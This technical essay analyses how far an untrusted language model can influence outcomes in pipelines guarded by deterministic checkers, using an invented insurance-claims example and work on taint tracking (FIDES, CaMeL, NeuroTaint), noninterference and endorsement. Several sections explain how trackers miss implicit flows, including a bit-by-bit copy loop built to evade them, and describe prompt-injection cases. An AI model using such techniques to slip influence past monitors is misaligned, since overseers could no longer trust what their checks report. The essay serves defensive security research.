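# What an untrusted model can still influence in a pipeline guarded by deterministic checks

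## Guarded pipelines and what it means to influence an outcome

A guarded pipeline is a system in which a language model's output must pass through deterministic code before it has an effect. The model reads material that ordinary programs handle badly, such as a scanned form or an email, and proposes a result. The code, or checker, validates the proposal, calculates with it or decides what happens next. Builders of such systems often say the code is responsible for correctness. How much the model can still influence the outcome is a question about information flow, which computer security researchers have studied since the 1970s.

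Calculation moved into code first. In program-aided language models (2023), the model writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it, so the model only has to break the problem into steps. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this technique scored 72% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and beat much larger models of the time. Control flow followed because, as *LLM-as-Code* (2026) explains, a model that controls its own loop through a list of web pages may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. Sampling cannot guarantee that a loop runs exactly as specified.

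Newer designs confine the model further. *Aray* (2026), a tool that builds harmless test files for malware-detection rules, mostly limits model calls to proposals and passes only typed entries to the code that constructs the file. If the ordinary parser succeeds, the model cannot reinterpret the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) similarly ranks mechanical checks above the model in evaluation, so a mechanical rejection always overrides a model's approval.

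*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) makes one of the strongest claims for code. In its design, a model writes a data-analysis program once, and the program then runs without the model. The paper claims that after validation, execution is free of hallucinations and any error is a programming error that someone can find and fix. A well-built checker does run as written and block anything that breaks its rules, which is useful, but this doesn't mean that only the code can be at fault for a wrong outcome, even if the model only makes proposals. If the model wrote the program, a programming error may be the model's own error that validation missed. If people wrote the program and the model supplies the data, the code can calculate correctly from a wrong figure.

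### An invented claims pipeline

Consider an insurer, invented for the purpose, that receives 10,000 scanned claims a year. A model reads each scan and outputs four fields:

- a category, one of eight, with payment caps of £200, £300 and so on up to £900
- an amount in whole pounds
- a confidence from 0 to 100
- an explanation in free text

If the confidence is at least 90, the checker looks up the cap for the category and automatically pays the amount or the cap, whichever is smaller. Otherwise it sends the case to a human reviewer. If the output is malformed, for example because a field is missing or the category is not one of the eight, the checker queries the model again up to three times, then sends the case to the reviewer if the output is still malformed.

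The trusted inputs are the table of caps, the threshold of 90, the retry limit, the claim number and the claimant's bank details on file. If the code has no bugs, the model cannot raise a cap, get the arithmetic wrong or send money to a stranger's account.

Suppose a claim is for a loss that was actually £150, and all the trusted inputs are fixed. If the model outputs the £200 category, an amount of £150 and a confidence of 95, the insurer pays £150. If it outputs the £900 category, an amount of £900 and a confidence of 95, the insurer pays £900. If it repeats the first answer with a confidence of 60, the insurer pays nothing until a reviewer has looked at the claim. The checker works correctly in all three cases. All three results are reachable outcomes, meaning final outcomes that some model output could bring about while the trusted inputs stay the same.

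### A model that reads hostile data, and a model nobody trusts

One reason a model might put £900 on a £150 claim is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads. In the claims pipeline, the attacker would be a claimant who prints a line addressed to the model at the foot of the form. Most published defences are designed for this threat. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, trust the user's messages, the configuration and the model itself. Their adversary can only tamper with data that the agent's tools fetch from untrusted sources. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, lets the attacker do more, including choose which content the model treats as an instruction, but still trusts the agent's plan and its monitor.

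The other threat is the model. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, assume that the agent may attempt any action, and assume nothing about its reasoning. They trust the code that intercepts actions, the record of what influenced what, the monitor, and the policy, which has to express faithfully what the user wants. *KAIJU* (2026), a gate between an agent and its tools, likewise does not let the model decide how much impact a tool has or who has clearance to use it. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, list misread specifications and hallucination as reasons for distrust, alongside deliberate subversion.

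Hostile data and an untrusted model are separate threats, even when the insurer's own clerk fills in the form. If hostile data is the only concern, the model's output counts as trustworthy because everything the model read was trustworthy. If the model is the concern, its output remains suspect. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that models make mistakes even on trusted data and that the consequences can be similar.

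An untrusted model is one whose output the analyst treats as if an adversary could have chosen it, whether because of bad input, error or the model's own aims. This assumption also covers injection, as long as the scan reaches the code only through the model, because an untrusted model could already output anything a hostile scan could make it output. Any limit on the untrusted model's influence therefore also limits the hostile claimant's. The drawback is that the analysis ignores any training the model has had to resist injection, however well that training works in practice.

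### Labels, Biba's rule and noninterference

We can reason about influence by giving each value a label that records whether untrusted sources could have affected it. The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with the ordering T ⊑ U, which means that data may flow from trusted places to untrusted ones but not the other way. When a program combines two values, the result takes the join of their labels, which is the lowest label at or above both. The join of T and T is T, and every other combination gives U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A lattice is an ordering in which every two labels have both a join and a meet, which is the highest label at or below both.

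Taint tracking passes these labels from inputs to everything a program computes from them. It has to account for inputs that affect which branch the program takes (an implicit flow) as well as inputs that are copied. Labels can only be tracked coarsely through a language model. *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that a model reads trusted instructions and untrusted material as one sequence, so its next word depends on both.

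The classic rule for such labels comes from Kenneth Biba, who wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for the US Air Force. Under Biba's strict integrity policy, every running program and every stored object has an integrity level. A program may read only objects at its own level or higher, and may write only to objects at its own level or lower. Biba proves that no sequence of permitted reads and writes can move information from a lower level to a higher one.

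A guarded pipeline deliberately breaks the rule, because the checker has to read the model's low-integrity output and issue a high-integrity payment. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything but drops to the level of any lower-integrity data it reads, so the checker would lose the right to pay once it read the output. The pipeline fits Biba's ring policy, under which a program may read anything, may write at or below its own level, and is responsible for validating what it reads. MITRE's report acknowledges that this gives weaker assurance against indirect sabotage, where the attacker supplies bad data instead of overwriting a protected record. For example, the insurer's model cannot write to the ledger, but it can supply the number that the checker writes there.

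Biba's rule concerns permission to read and write. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined a property that concerns effects instead, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. This holds if, for any sequence of commands, deleting every command the first group issued leaves the output that each member of the second group sees unchanged. The definition also applies to systems with manual parts, so it can cover a claims reviewer.

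For a program with inputs and outputs the test becomes a comparison of two runs. Write *t* for the trusted inputs, *u* for the model's output and *P*(*t*, *u*) for what the pipeline finally does. Noninterference requires that

for all *t*, *u*₁ and *u*₂: *P*(*t*, *u*₁) = *P*(*t*, *u*₂).

Two runs with the same trusted inputs must have the same outcome, whatever the model produced in each. Treating the model's output as an input removes the model's randomness from the analysis, since the remaining code is deterministic. Suppose the insurer regards the payment as a trusted sink, an action that should depend only on trusted values. The pipeline then fails the requirement, because the same *t* led to a payment of £150 in one run and £900 in another.

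No single run can establish noninterference. On the claim above, with the honest output, a second checker that ignores the model and pays £150 on every claim would receive the same inputs and pay the same sum as the first. The second checker has noninterference and the first lacks it, so that run's inputs and outputs can't show whether a checker has the property. A year of logs can't establish it either. Each of the 10,000 claims has its own claim number, which is a trusted input, so no two runs in the log agree on *t*. A checker that ignored the model and looked up each payment by claim number in a fixed table could have left exactly the same log. Rerunning one claim with a different model output can refute noninterference in a minute, but proving it takes an argument about the code that covers all pairs of runs. Computer scientists call such properties hyperproperties because they describe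 sets of runs rather than individual runs.

Noninterference is usually too strict a requirement for a whole system. Dongol points out that a useful agent violates it by design, because it pays the amount stated on an invoice that an attacker may have written. Dongol proposes relative integrity, which compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and never obeys instructions found in untrusted content. An agent that obeys an added line saying "also pay Mallory £1000" fails the comparison, since no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. But an agent that pays Mallory because the invoice says "change the payee to Mallory" passes, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the payee field said so. Relative integrity therefore rules out the influence added by obeying injected text, but not the influence that the task itself gives to whoever fills in the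 invoice, which is most of the problem in a claims pipeline.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) relaxes the demand in another way, by letting an agent's decision depend on the task-relevant content of untrusted data but requiring it to stay the same when only irrelevant content changes. This standard is attractive for an insurer, but someone still has to decide which marks on a scan are relevant.

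Full independence remains practical for parts of a system. *Trident* (2026) divides an agent among three models. The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request, a root policy and the tool definitions. Tool results and the planner's proposals never enter its context, so they cannot influence the policy.

### Invariance and independence

What a checker provides is something else. Li, Mao and Zdancewic (2003), in *Information Integrity Policies*, wrote down its general form two decades before anyone put a language model behind one. Let *f* be a piece of program, φ a test of quality that code can compute, and *b* a default value that passes the test. The guarded version *g* works like this:

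*g*(*a*) = *f*(*a*) if φ(*f*(*a*)) holds, and *b* otherwise.

Every result of *g* satisfies φ, whatever *f* does. The claims pipeline differs slightly because it lowers any amount above the cap to the cap, and its fallback is a person instead of a default value.

This property, that every accepted result satisfies a rule, is invariance. It differs from noninterference, which requires that the result not depend on the model. Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld (2010), in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, treat the two as separate facets of integrity. Their most general invariant links the value of one expression before a run to the value of another afterwards, and a program satisfies it if each of its runs does. A checker can therefore enforce it one run at a time. They note that no such invariant can express the requirement that untrusted inputs have no influence on trusted outputs.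 Their example of that requirement is an aircraft in which input to the entertainment system must not affect the autopilot. Keeping the autopilot within safe headings would not be enough to meet it, because a passenger who could choose among those headings would still influence the aircraft's course.

Neither property brings the other with it. Leaving the confidence threshold aside, compare four rules the insurer might use to pay a claim:

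| Payment rule | Never pays more than £900 | Independent of the model |
|---|---|---|
| min(amount, cap) | Yes | No |
| The amount exactly as the model states it | No | No |
| £150 on every claim | Yes | Yes |
| £5,000 on every claim | No | Yes |

The flat £150 has both properties but is useless as insurance. Li and colleagues make the same point with the example of a method that takes a trusted argument and returns a supposedly trusted value. The method can satisfy noninterference and still return double the argument, or an arbitrary constant. Noninterference controls where data flows but doesn't constrain what the program does with it. This hardly matters for secrecy, since garbling a secret only makes it safer, but garbling a payment makes it wrong. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, had already argued from business practice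 that a lattice model is not enough to characterise integrity.

*PerMIT* (2026), which protects the long-term memory of agents, proves machine-checked theorems in the tradition of Goguen and Meseguer. Under one theorem, no value of untrusted origin reaches a sensitive action unless the user approved that exact value for that exact action. This deliberate relabelling is called endorsement. *PerMIT* calls another of its guarantees "reasoning integrity" but does not claim that the reasoning is correct.

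The accepted set is all the results that the checker would let through for a given trusted input. A rule makes the result independent of the model in one situation, when this set has exactly one member, because the model then cannot choose which result gets past the checker. Henniger and colleagues build a programming language on this idea. A person writes only a specification, and a model writes the code and a proof that the code meets it. The model must also prove that the specification is unambiguous: for every valid input *x* and any two outputs *o*₁ and *o*₂ that satisfy it, *o*₁ = *o*₂. A further proof shows that some valid output exists. For example, the maximum of a list can be specified as a number that is in the list and that no element exceeds, and only one number fits. The model can still write slow code, but it cannot change the answer.

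The insurer cannot do the same, because a rule that allowed only the correct payment would have to use the loss. The loss appears on the scan, which the insurer's code could not read, so the insurer bought a model to read it.

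## How taint tracking follows model output, and what it misses

The insurer cannot make its payments independent of the model, but it can use taint tracking to record where the model's influence goes. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed at Microsoft, applies this technique to language-model agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES as part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents.

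### Labels in an agent loop

An agent alternates between asking a model what to do next and running the tool that the model picks. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, T or U, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. For integrity, the basic loop works like this:

1. The system prompt and the user's message enter the conversation with the label T.
2. The planner, which is the ordinary code that runs the loop, keeps one label for the whole conversation. This is the join of the labels on all the messages so far.
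3. When the planner queries the model, the response gets the join of the labels on everything the model received.
4. If the response is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments inherit that label.
5. The loop checks the call against a policy and stops if the call breaks it.
6. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool may read. Anything the tool may write to gets the same label.
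7. The result enters the conversation, and the loop returns to step 2.

The strict integrity policy allows a consequential action, such as sending money, only if the call and all its arguments are T. Suppose the insurer replaced its pipeline with such an agent and a clerk typed "pay claim 4417". The request is T, but the scan is U, so the conversation becomes U once the agent reads the scan. When the model then calls the payment tool, the call is also U, and the policy blocks it whether or not the scan contained an attack. In this basic loop, a single untrusted message blocks every consequential action for the rest of the conversation.

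### Hiding untrusted data in variables

The full FIDES planner avoids this by keeping untrusted data out of the conversation. If a field in a tool's result has a higher label than the conversation, the planner stores the field and its label in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, so the conversation stays T. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the planner fills in the contents before the policy check. A call can therefore be T while one of its arguments is U.

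When a task requires a model to understand the hidden text, the planner can send the text to a second, isolated model with no tools, and store the answer in another variable labelled U. The main model can also open a variable, but this raises the conversation's label to match. FIDES can make exceptions for answers of a limited type, such as yes or no.

For claim 4417, the main model could call the payment tool with an amount it has never seen. The strict policy would block the payment because the amount is labelled U. But Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for sending money in their experiments, which checks the label on the call and ignores the labels on the arguments. Under that policy, the insurer would pay whatever amount the isolated model read off the scan, though the scan couldn't change which tool ran. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this kind of influence. In their example,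 an agent summarises three emails, one of which could instruct the isolated model to write an empty summary.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 prompt-injection tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They used GPT-4o and paired each ordinary task with every injection task in the same environment. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, whose main model could still open a variable and act on the contents. With policy checks, no injections succeeded against either.

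The zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspecting them by hand. The kinds of injection they discounted across all the agents include one that makes a travel assistant praise a particular place. They do not try to prevent this, because it changes only the text that the user reads. That text carries a U label, which an interface could display.

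The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Basic agent | Basic agent with checks | FIDES | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Policy checks lowered the basic agent's banking score by 61 points and FIDES's by 12.5. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy correctly blocks the payment. A better model helps somewhat, though it can't complete a payment that the policy forbids. With checks on, FIDES averaged 8 points above the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points above it with o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, which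 made better use of variables.

Taint tracking also doesn't check whether a decision is sensible. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were labeled trusted, but one transaction's description was labeled untrusted, so the planner hid it in a variable. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed this because the decision used only trusted data, even though the agent had ignored relevant evidence.

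### Explicit and implicit flows

A tracker can only label a model's response as a whole, but it can follow ordinary code line by line. Influence can travel through code in two ways. An explicit flow copies a value or computes with it:

```
payment = min(amount, cap)
```

The amount came from the model, so the payment gets the label U. An implicit flow goes through a branch:

```
if category == 8:
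    cap = 900
else:
    cap = 200
```

The insurer wrote the number in `cap` as a constant, and the code copies nothing into it from the model's output. But the model chose the category, so it also chose the cap. A tracker that follows only explicit flows would label the cap T. If the insurer paid the full cap on every claim, the tracker would also label the payment T, although the model had chosen between £200 and £900.

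The usual remedy is a program-counter label, which records the labels of the conditions that led the program to the current line. Inside the branch above, the program-counter label is U because the category is U. Every assignment joins this label with the value's label, so the cap becomes U whichever branch runs.

### Explicit secrecy

The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues give for their basic loop is weaker than noninterference. It is called explicit secrecy, and it concerns confidentiality. Take a run that starts from stored data *d*₁, and let *g* be the function that describes what the steps of that run do to the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

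for every *d*₂ with the same public data as *d*₁, *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also have the same public data.

This means that if the agent repeated exactly the same steps with different secrets, the public data would come out the same. The definition holds the steps fixed, so it ignores the possibility that different secrets would have led to different steps. For example, let `s` be a secret bit and `out` a public variable. The program `out = s` fails the test, because repeating the copy with a different secret gives a different result. Now consider this program:

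```
if s:
    out = 1
else:
    out = 0
```

If the secret is 1, the only step that changes the data is "set `out` to 1", and repeating that step with a secret of 0 still sets `out` to 1. The program therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, even though `out` always ends up equal to the secret. Similarly, someone who can see which tools an agent calls may learn something about the secrets it has read. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets, and the formal model assumes the language model is deterministic.

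Costa and colleagues accept these gaps because noninterference would be too restrictive. It would in effect stop an agent from calling any tool that might write public data once it had called one that might read a secret. TaintDroid, a taint tracker for smartphones, made the same compromise.

The formal appendix to the FIDES paper covers only explicit secrecy, although Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, credit FIDES with a stronger result, a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop. There is still a simple argument for integrity in the basic loop under the strict policy, if the model is deterministic and the consequential tools read no untrusted data themselves. Everything the agent does before its first untrusted read depends only on trusted data, and the policy blocks every consequential action afterwards, so changing the untrusted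 data cannot change which consequential actions happen. Dongol proves integrity for a monitor that works on this principle, denying the agent's requests after an untrusted read until a fresh session clears the context.

This reasoning fails under the looser policy, which allows untrusted arguments in consequential actions. It also relies on trusting the model, since the model's response to trusted messages is itself treated as trusted (T).

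### An assignment that never runs

Program-counter labels have a gap of their own. J. S. Fenton described it in 1974, and Dorothy Denning rewrote his example as conventional code two years later. Let `u` be an untrusted bit, and let the other two variables start with the label T:

```
tmp = True
pay = True
if u:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    pay = False
```

| | If `u` is true | If `u` is false |
|---|---|---|
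| `tmp` after the first branch | False, labelled U | True, labelled T |
| The assignment `pay = False` | Does not run | Runs, under a trusted condition |
| `pay` at the end | True, labelled T | False, labelled T |

In both cases `pay` ends up equal to `u`, with the label T. When `u` is true, the tracker correctly raises the label on `tmp`. But the line that would have changed `pay` doesn't run, so the tracker never raises the label on `pay`. Skipping that line still passes information from `u` to `pay`, and a tracker that updates labels only on the lines that run will miss it.

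Garby and colleagues found the same leak in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program from the user's request and a special interpreter runs it with labels on the data. In their example, an agent manages a customer's account, and CaMeL correctly blocks an email if the program sends it inside a branch that depends on the secret balance. A program like the one above can instead record whether the balance is over the threshold in a variable that CaMeL treats as public, and the email then goes out. They also found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a string. A tracking guarantee covers only the data flows that are tracked. Tracking all of them is hard, and Garby and colleagues don't blame the gaps on careless engineering.

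One repair is to analyse the whole program before it runs and label `pay` U in either case, because the second branch might change it. This is difficult for agents, which often generate code as they go. The other repair, which Austin and Flanagan introduced in 2009, is to stop the program before it changes a trusted variable inside an untrusted branch. The program above would then stop at `tmp = False` if `u` is true, and finish if `u` is false. It would never produce a wrongly labelled `pay` of True, but whether it finished would still depend on `u`.

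### When the untrusted party writes the program

How much a missed implicit flow matters depends largely on who wrote the program. An honest programmer has no reason to copy a number through branches. The implicit flows in the insurer's checker are likely to be a handful of choices, such as the choice of cap, that a colleague could list in an afternoon. But someone who wants to defeat the tracker can turn any copy into a series of branches. This code copies an amount of up to 1,023 one binary digit at a time:

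```
out = 0
for k in range(10):
    if bit(amount, k):
        out = out + 2**k
```

Each step only adds a constant, so a tracker that ignores implicit flows would label `out` as T, even though its final value equals the amount. *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, 2008) makes this argument about malicious software. It finds that taint tracking is good at catching attacks on benign programs, but that attackers can design malicious programs to evade it.

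The argument applies to agents because a model often writes the plan or the code. FIDES and CaMeL are designed to keep hostile data away from the model that does the planning. This works against a hostile claimant, who then can't influence the plan, but not against an untrusted model, which could write the copying code itself. The insurer can tolerate some missed implicit flows only if its own staff, rather than a model, write the checker.

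### When everything carries the same label

Tracking every flow causes the opposite problem, because an analyst who distrusts the model has to label all its responses U, whatever it has read. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* similarly recommends, as a rule of thumb, that designers assume a model mistake or an injection could cause any action the agent can take for a user.

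On that assumption, a tracker with program-counter labels would label the claims pipeline as follows:

| Item | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Category, amount, confidence and explanation | U | The model wrote them |
| Size of the payment | U | The code computes it from the amount and category |
| Account number | T | It comes from the insurer's files |
| Whether the transfer happens | U | It depends on the confidence |
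| Whether a reviewer gets the case | U | It depends on the confidence |

The labels are correct, and they show that the model can't redirect a payment to another account. But every decision about the claim is labelled U, so the insurer makes either no automatic payments, if the policy requires T, or all of them, if the policy accepts U. The labels also don't record how much influence the model has, so a payment it can raise by £1 gets the same label as one it can set freely. This is over-tainting, where labels spread so far that they no longer separate safe cases from dangerous ones.

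Some systems try to recover precision by working out which messages influenced a response, then querying the model again with only those messages so the new response can carry a lower label. This helps if the U label came from one irrelevant email, but it can't help an analyst who distrusts the model itself, because the model produces every response.

### A noninterference theorem for agent programs

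Garby and colleagues show how to track both kinds of flow in an agent and prove that the tracking works. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language in which a program can prompt a model, hold a side conversation that leaves no trace in the main one, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. The interpreter runs the model's code with the program-counter label set to the conversation's label. Code from a model that has read untrusted data can therefore produce only untrusted values, unless the program relabelled that data as trusted before the model read it.

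Conversations are the only values in the language that a program can change in place. If code in an untrusted branch tries to add a message to a trusted conversation, the interpreter stops the program. This closes the gap that Fenton described.

The main result is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It modifies the usual comparison of two runs with the same trusted inputs and different untrusted ones. The theorem allows untrusted data to affect whether a program finishes, since a program may loop forever or stop at a failed label check. It also compares the probabilities of trusted outcomes instead of single outcomes, because a model responds at random. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the program never finishes.

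Write *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) for the probability of a trusted outcome *q* under the two inputs. The theorem says that *μ* and *ν* are always compatible, which means that some *ω* exists such that

*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) for every *q*, and the sum of all *ω*(*q*) is at most 1.

Suppose a program is meant to reach a trusted decision to approve or refuse something, and we run it with three different untrusted documents:

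| Document | Approve | Refuse | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A and B are compatible because the larger figures in each column add up to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. For A and C, they add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the theorem rules out any program that behaves this way. More generally, half the total difference between *μ* and *ν* can't exceed the average chance of not finishing, which is 0.1 here. Half the total difference is exactly 0.1 for A and B, and 0.3 for A and C. If a program always finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

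Garby and colleagues tried a simpler definition that compares only the runs that finish, and found that it was wrong. For example, one document might lead to approval half the time and refusal half the time, while another has the same effect except that the runs that would have ended in refusal never finish. Among finished runs, the approval rate rises from 50% to 100%, so the simpler definition would report a leak even though the change of document affected only whether the program finished.

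The proof constructs *ω* by imagining a second interpreter. This interpreter skips any part of the computation whose label rises above what the observer may see, and puts a dummy value in its place. Three facts about it are enough:

- Every trusted outcome is at least as probable as under the real interpreter, because the skipped parts can no longer stop the program.
- The probabilities are the same for both inputs, because the interpreter skips everything that depends on the difference between them.
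- The probabilities add up to at most 1.

The skipping interpreter's probabilities therefore serve as *ω*. In an earlier proof, Smith and Alpízar deleted the corresponding parts from the program's text in advance. That is impossible here because the model may write some of the program during the run.

Garby and colleagues checked the theorem and its lemmas in Lean, a proof checker, using only Lean's three standard axioms. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, and another checked theorem shows that its results follow the probabilities the main theorem describes, so the proof covers the interpreter that runs. The proof doesn't assume that the model behaves well or that the parser handles a hostile response sensibly.

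The theorem about the interpreter also assumes that each model response is an independent draw from fixed probabilities, given the conversation so far, and Lean treats the network call to the model as a function whose contents it can't inspect. All data sources have to be part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation because real tools act on the outside world. Developers have to label the sources correctly and put label checks in front of sensitive actions. Whether a run finishes can reveal about one bit, and these bits add up if outside code keeps retrying. The integrity guarantee doesn't cover programs that use the language's command for relabelling untrusted values as trusted.

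For the insurer, the larger difficulty is that the theorem holds the model fixed and varies only the untrusted data. Even a fully compromised model's plan would have to comply with the policy that the tools enforce, as Garby and colleagues write. But a response to a trusted prompt counts as trusted, so if the model wrote its plan from a trusted request, any amount it invented would be labelled T and would pass the check. The insurer could label the prompt U, which would also label the response U and keep it out of trusted outcomes, but a payment tool that requires a trusted amount would then never pay a claim.

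### Estimating influence after the fact

If labels are too coarse, an alternative is to estimate whether an untrusted source actually influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's log after a run. It first builds a graph of where each piece of content came from and where it went, including content that the agent stored and retrieved in a later session. For each sensitive action, it checks the arguments for untrusted content, comparing meaning as well as wording so that paraphrases count. If it finds none, it removes the untrusted source or replaces it with something neutral, and tests whether the agent would still have taken the action.

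This last step is meant for implicit flows inside the model. In one scenario, a poisoned search result describes a procedure in which the agent must submit its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent obeys by calling a different tool. NeuroTaint detects the influence because the agent doesn't make that call when the search result is neutral.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. They built this benchmark because they knew of no existing one that labelled such flows. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it flagged were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

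The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES prevents attacks. Used as a detector, FIDES flags any path from a web-scraping tool to a report-writing tool, including harmless ones, but a system meant to prevent attacks may block such paths on purpose. Cai and colleagues also list the poisoned search result as a case that FIDES misses. But in the loop that Costa and colleagues published, the strict policy would block the agent's next call, which would be labeled U because the model had read the search result.

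NeuroTaint's own score is good for an audit tool, but the tool missed about one real flow in fifteen, and an attacker who can experiment will look for the ones it misses. It also works after the run, when the insurer has already sent the money. Replacing a source with neutral text tests only one alternative, so even if the agent acts the same way, some other text might still have changed what it did. The test therefore can't establish noninterference, which requires the same outcome for every possible source.

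The threat model also fits the insurer poorly. Cai and colleagues consider an outsider who publishes web pages, sends emails or adds entries to shared databases. They exclude attacks through images, but the insurer's claims arrive as images. NeuroTaint also uses the agent's written reasoning as evidence, and an untrusted model could make that reasoning misleading.

Even a perfect detector would not solve the insurer's problem, because it would correctly report that untrusted data had influenced every automatic payment. The insurer wants each payment to depend on what the scan shows, so replacing a scan with a blank form should change the payment.

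## Endorsement, or relabelling model output as trusted

Noninterference would make the insurer's model useless. If *P*(*t*, *u*) were the same for every model output *u*, the insurer could replace the model with one fixed output and make the same payments. A guarded pipeline that needs its model must therefore let untrusted data affect at least one trusted sink.

An endorsement is a step that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Programmers rarely mark these steps. A schema check that turns model output into a typed record is an endorsement if later code treats the record as fact, and so is a reviewer's click on "approve". In the claims pipeline, the endorsement happens on the unmarked line where the checker passes `min(amount, cap)` to the payment function.

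Some research languages have an explicit command for endorsement. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) studies a small language in which `x = endorse(e)` works like an ordinary assignment, except that it changes the value's label. The command doesn't test the value, so a wrong amount stays wrong but is now labelled T. The trace of the run records which endorsement ran and with what value.

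### Checked endorsement

Real systems usually accept untrusted data only if it passes a test. Askarov and Myers call this checked endorsement and write it as

`endorse(x) if test then A else B`

The program treats `x` as trusted in branch A, which runs if the test succeeds, and as untrusted in branch B.

One of their examples is a server that must not release new data before an embargo ends. A requester who supplies the time of the request can claim that the embargo is already over. The server therefore endorses the request time only if it is no later than the time on the server's own clock. The requester can still choose any time in the past, but this doesn't get them the data early.

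The test itself may use untrusted values only if the command also endorses them. The insurer could not write `endorse(amount) if amount <= caps[category]`, because the model chose the category and so chose the cap that the amount has to pass. Leaving out retries, an acceptable version of the pipeline is:

```
endorse(category, amount, confidence)
    if category in caps and confidence >= 90
then pay(min(amount, caps[category]))
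else send_to_reviewer()
```

Askarov and Myers show that, in any program that passes their type checker, a checked endorsement of *n* variables is equivalent to *n* + 1 plain endorsements, one for each variable and one for the result of the test. Here that result decides whether a person sees the claim before the insurer pays, so the model influences that decision as well as the three values.

The insurer's test is also weaker than the server's. The server can tell from a clock whether a request time is in the past, but the insurer can't tell from its table of caps whether a loss was £150 or £900.

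### Attacker impact

Attacker impact describes how much an attacker's choice mattered in a particular run. Askarov and Myers model an attack as code inserted at marked places in a program. This code can change untrusted variables but not trusted ones. They then record the trusted events, which are assignments to trusted variables and the end of the program. For a program *c*, a starting memory *m* and a sequence of trusted events *e*,

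impact(*c*, *m*, *e*) = the set of attacks *a* such that running *c* with *a* from *m* produces *e*.

The smaller the set of attacks that would have led to the same trusted events, the more powerful the attacker. If the set contains every possible attack, the attacker's choice made no difference, whereas if it contains only one, any other choice would have changed those events.

Suppose the cap is fixed at £200 and the model can output any whole number of pounds from 0 to 999. An attack is then a choice among 1,000 amounts. The table gives the size of the impact set for three versions of the payment line.

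| Payment line | Model outputs 150 | Model outputs 700 |
|---|---|---|
| `payment = 150` | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| `payment = min(amount, 200)` | 1 | 800 |
| `payment = amount` | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the cap makes all 800 outputs from 200 to 999, including 700, lead to the same £200 payment. Only an output of 150 leads to a payment of £150. Below the cap, the model controls the payment to the pound, just as it would with no cap.

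The middle line has 201 impact sets, one for each payment from £0 to £200. For a program that always finishes, the number of impact sets equals the number of reachable outcomes. This count does not measure how much money separates the outcomes.

### Robustness

A program that may endorse untrusted values needs a weaker requirement than noninterference. Robustness allows the untrusted party to supply a value but not to decide what the program endorses. The idea began as robust declassification, which requires that an attacker cannot influence which secrets a program releases. Askarov and Myers extend it to integrity.

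Their definition compares attacks at each trusted event and requires all those that lead to a further trusted event to lead to the same one. It exempts an attack if its run matches the original at every endorsement up to some point and then endorses a different value. An endorsement therefore excuses only the differences that follow from the endorsed value.

| Program | Robust? |
|---|---|
| `payment = amount` | No |
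| `payment = endorse(amount)` | Yes |
| `if confidence >= 90: payment = endorse(amount)` | No |

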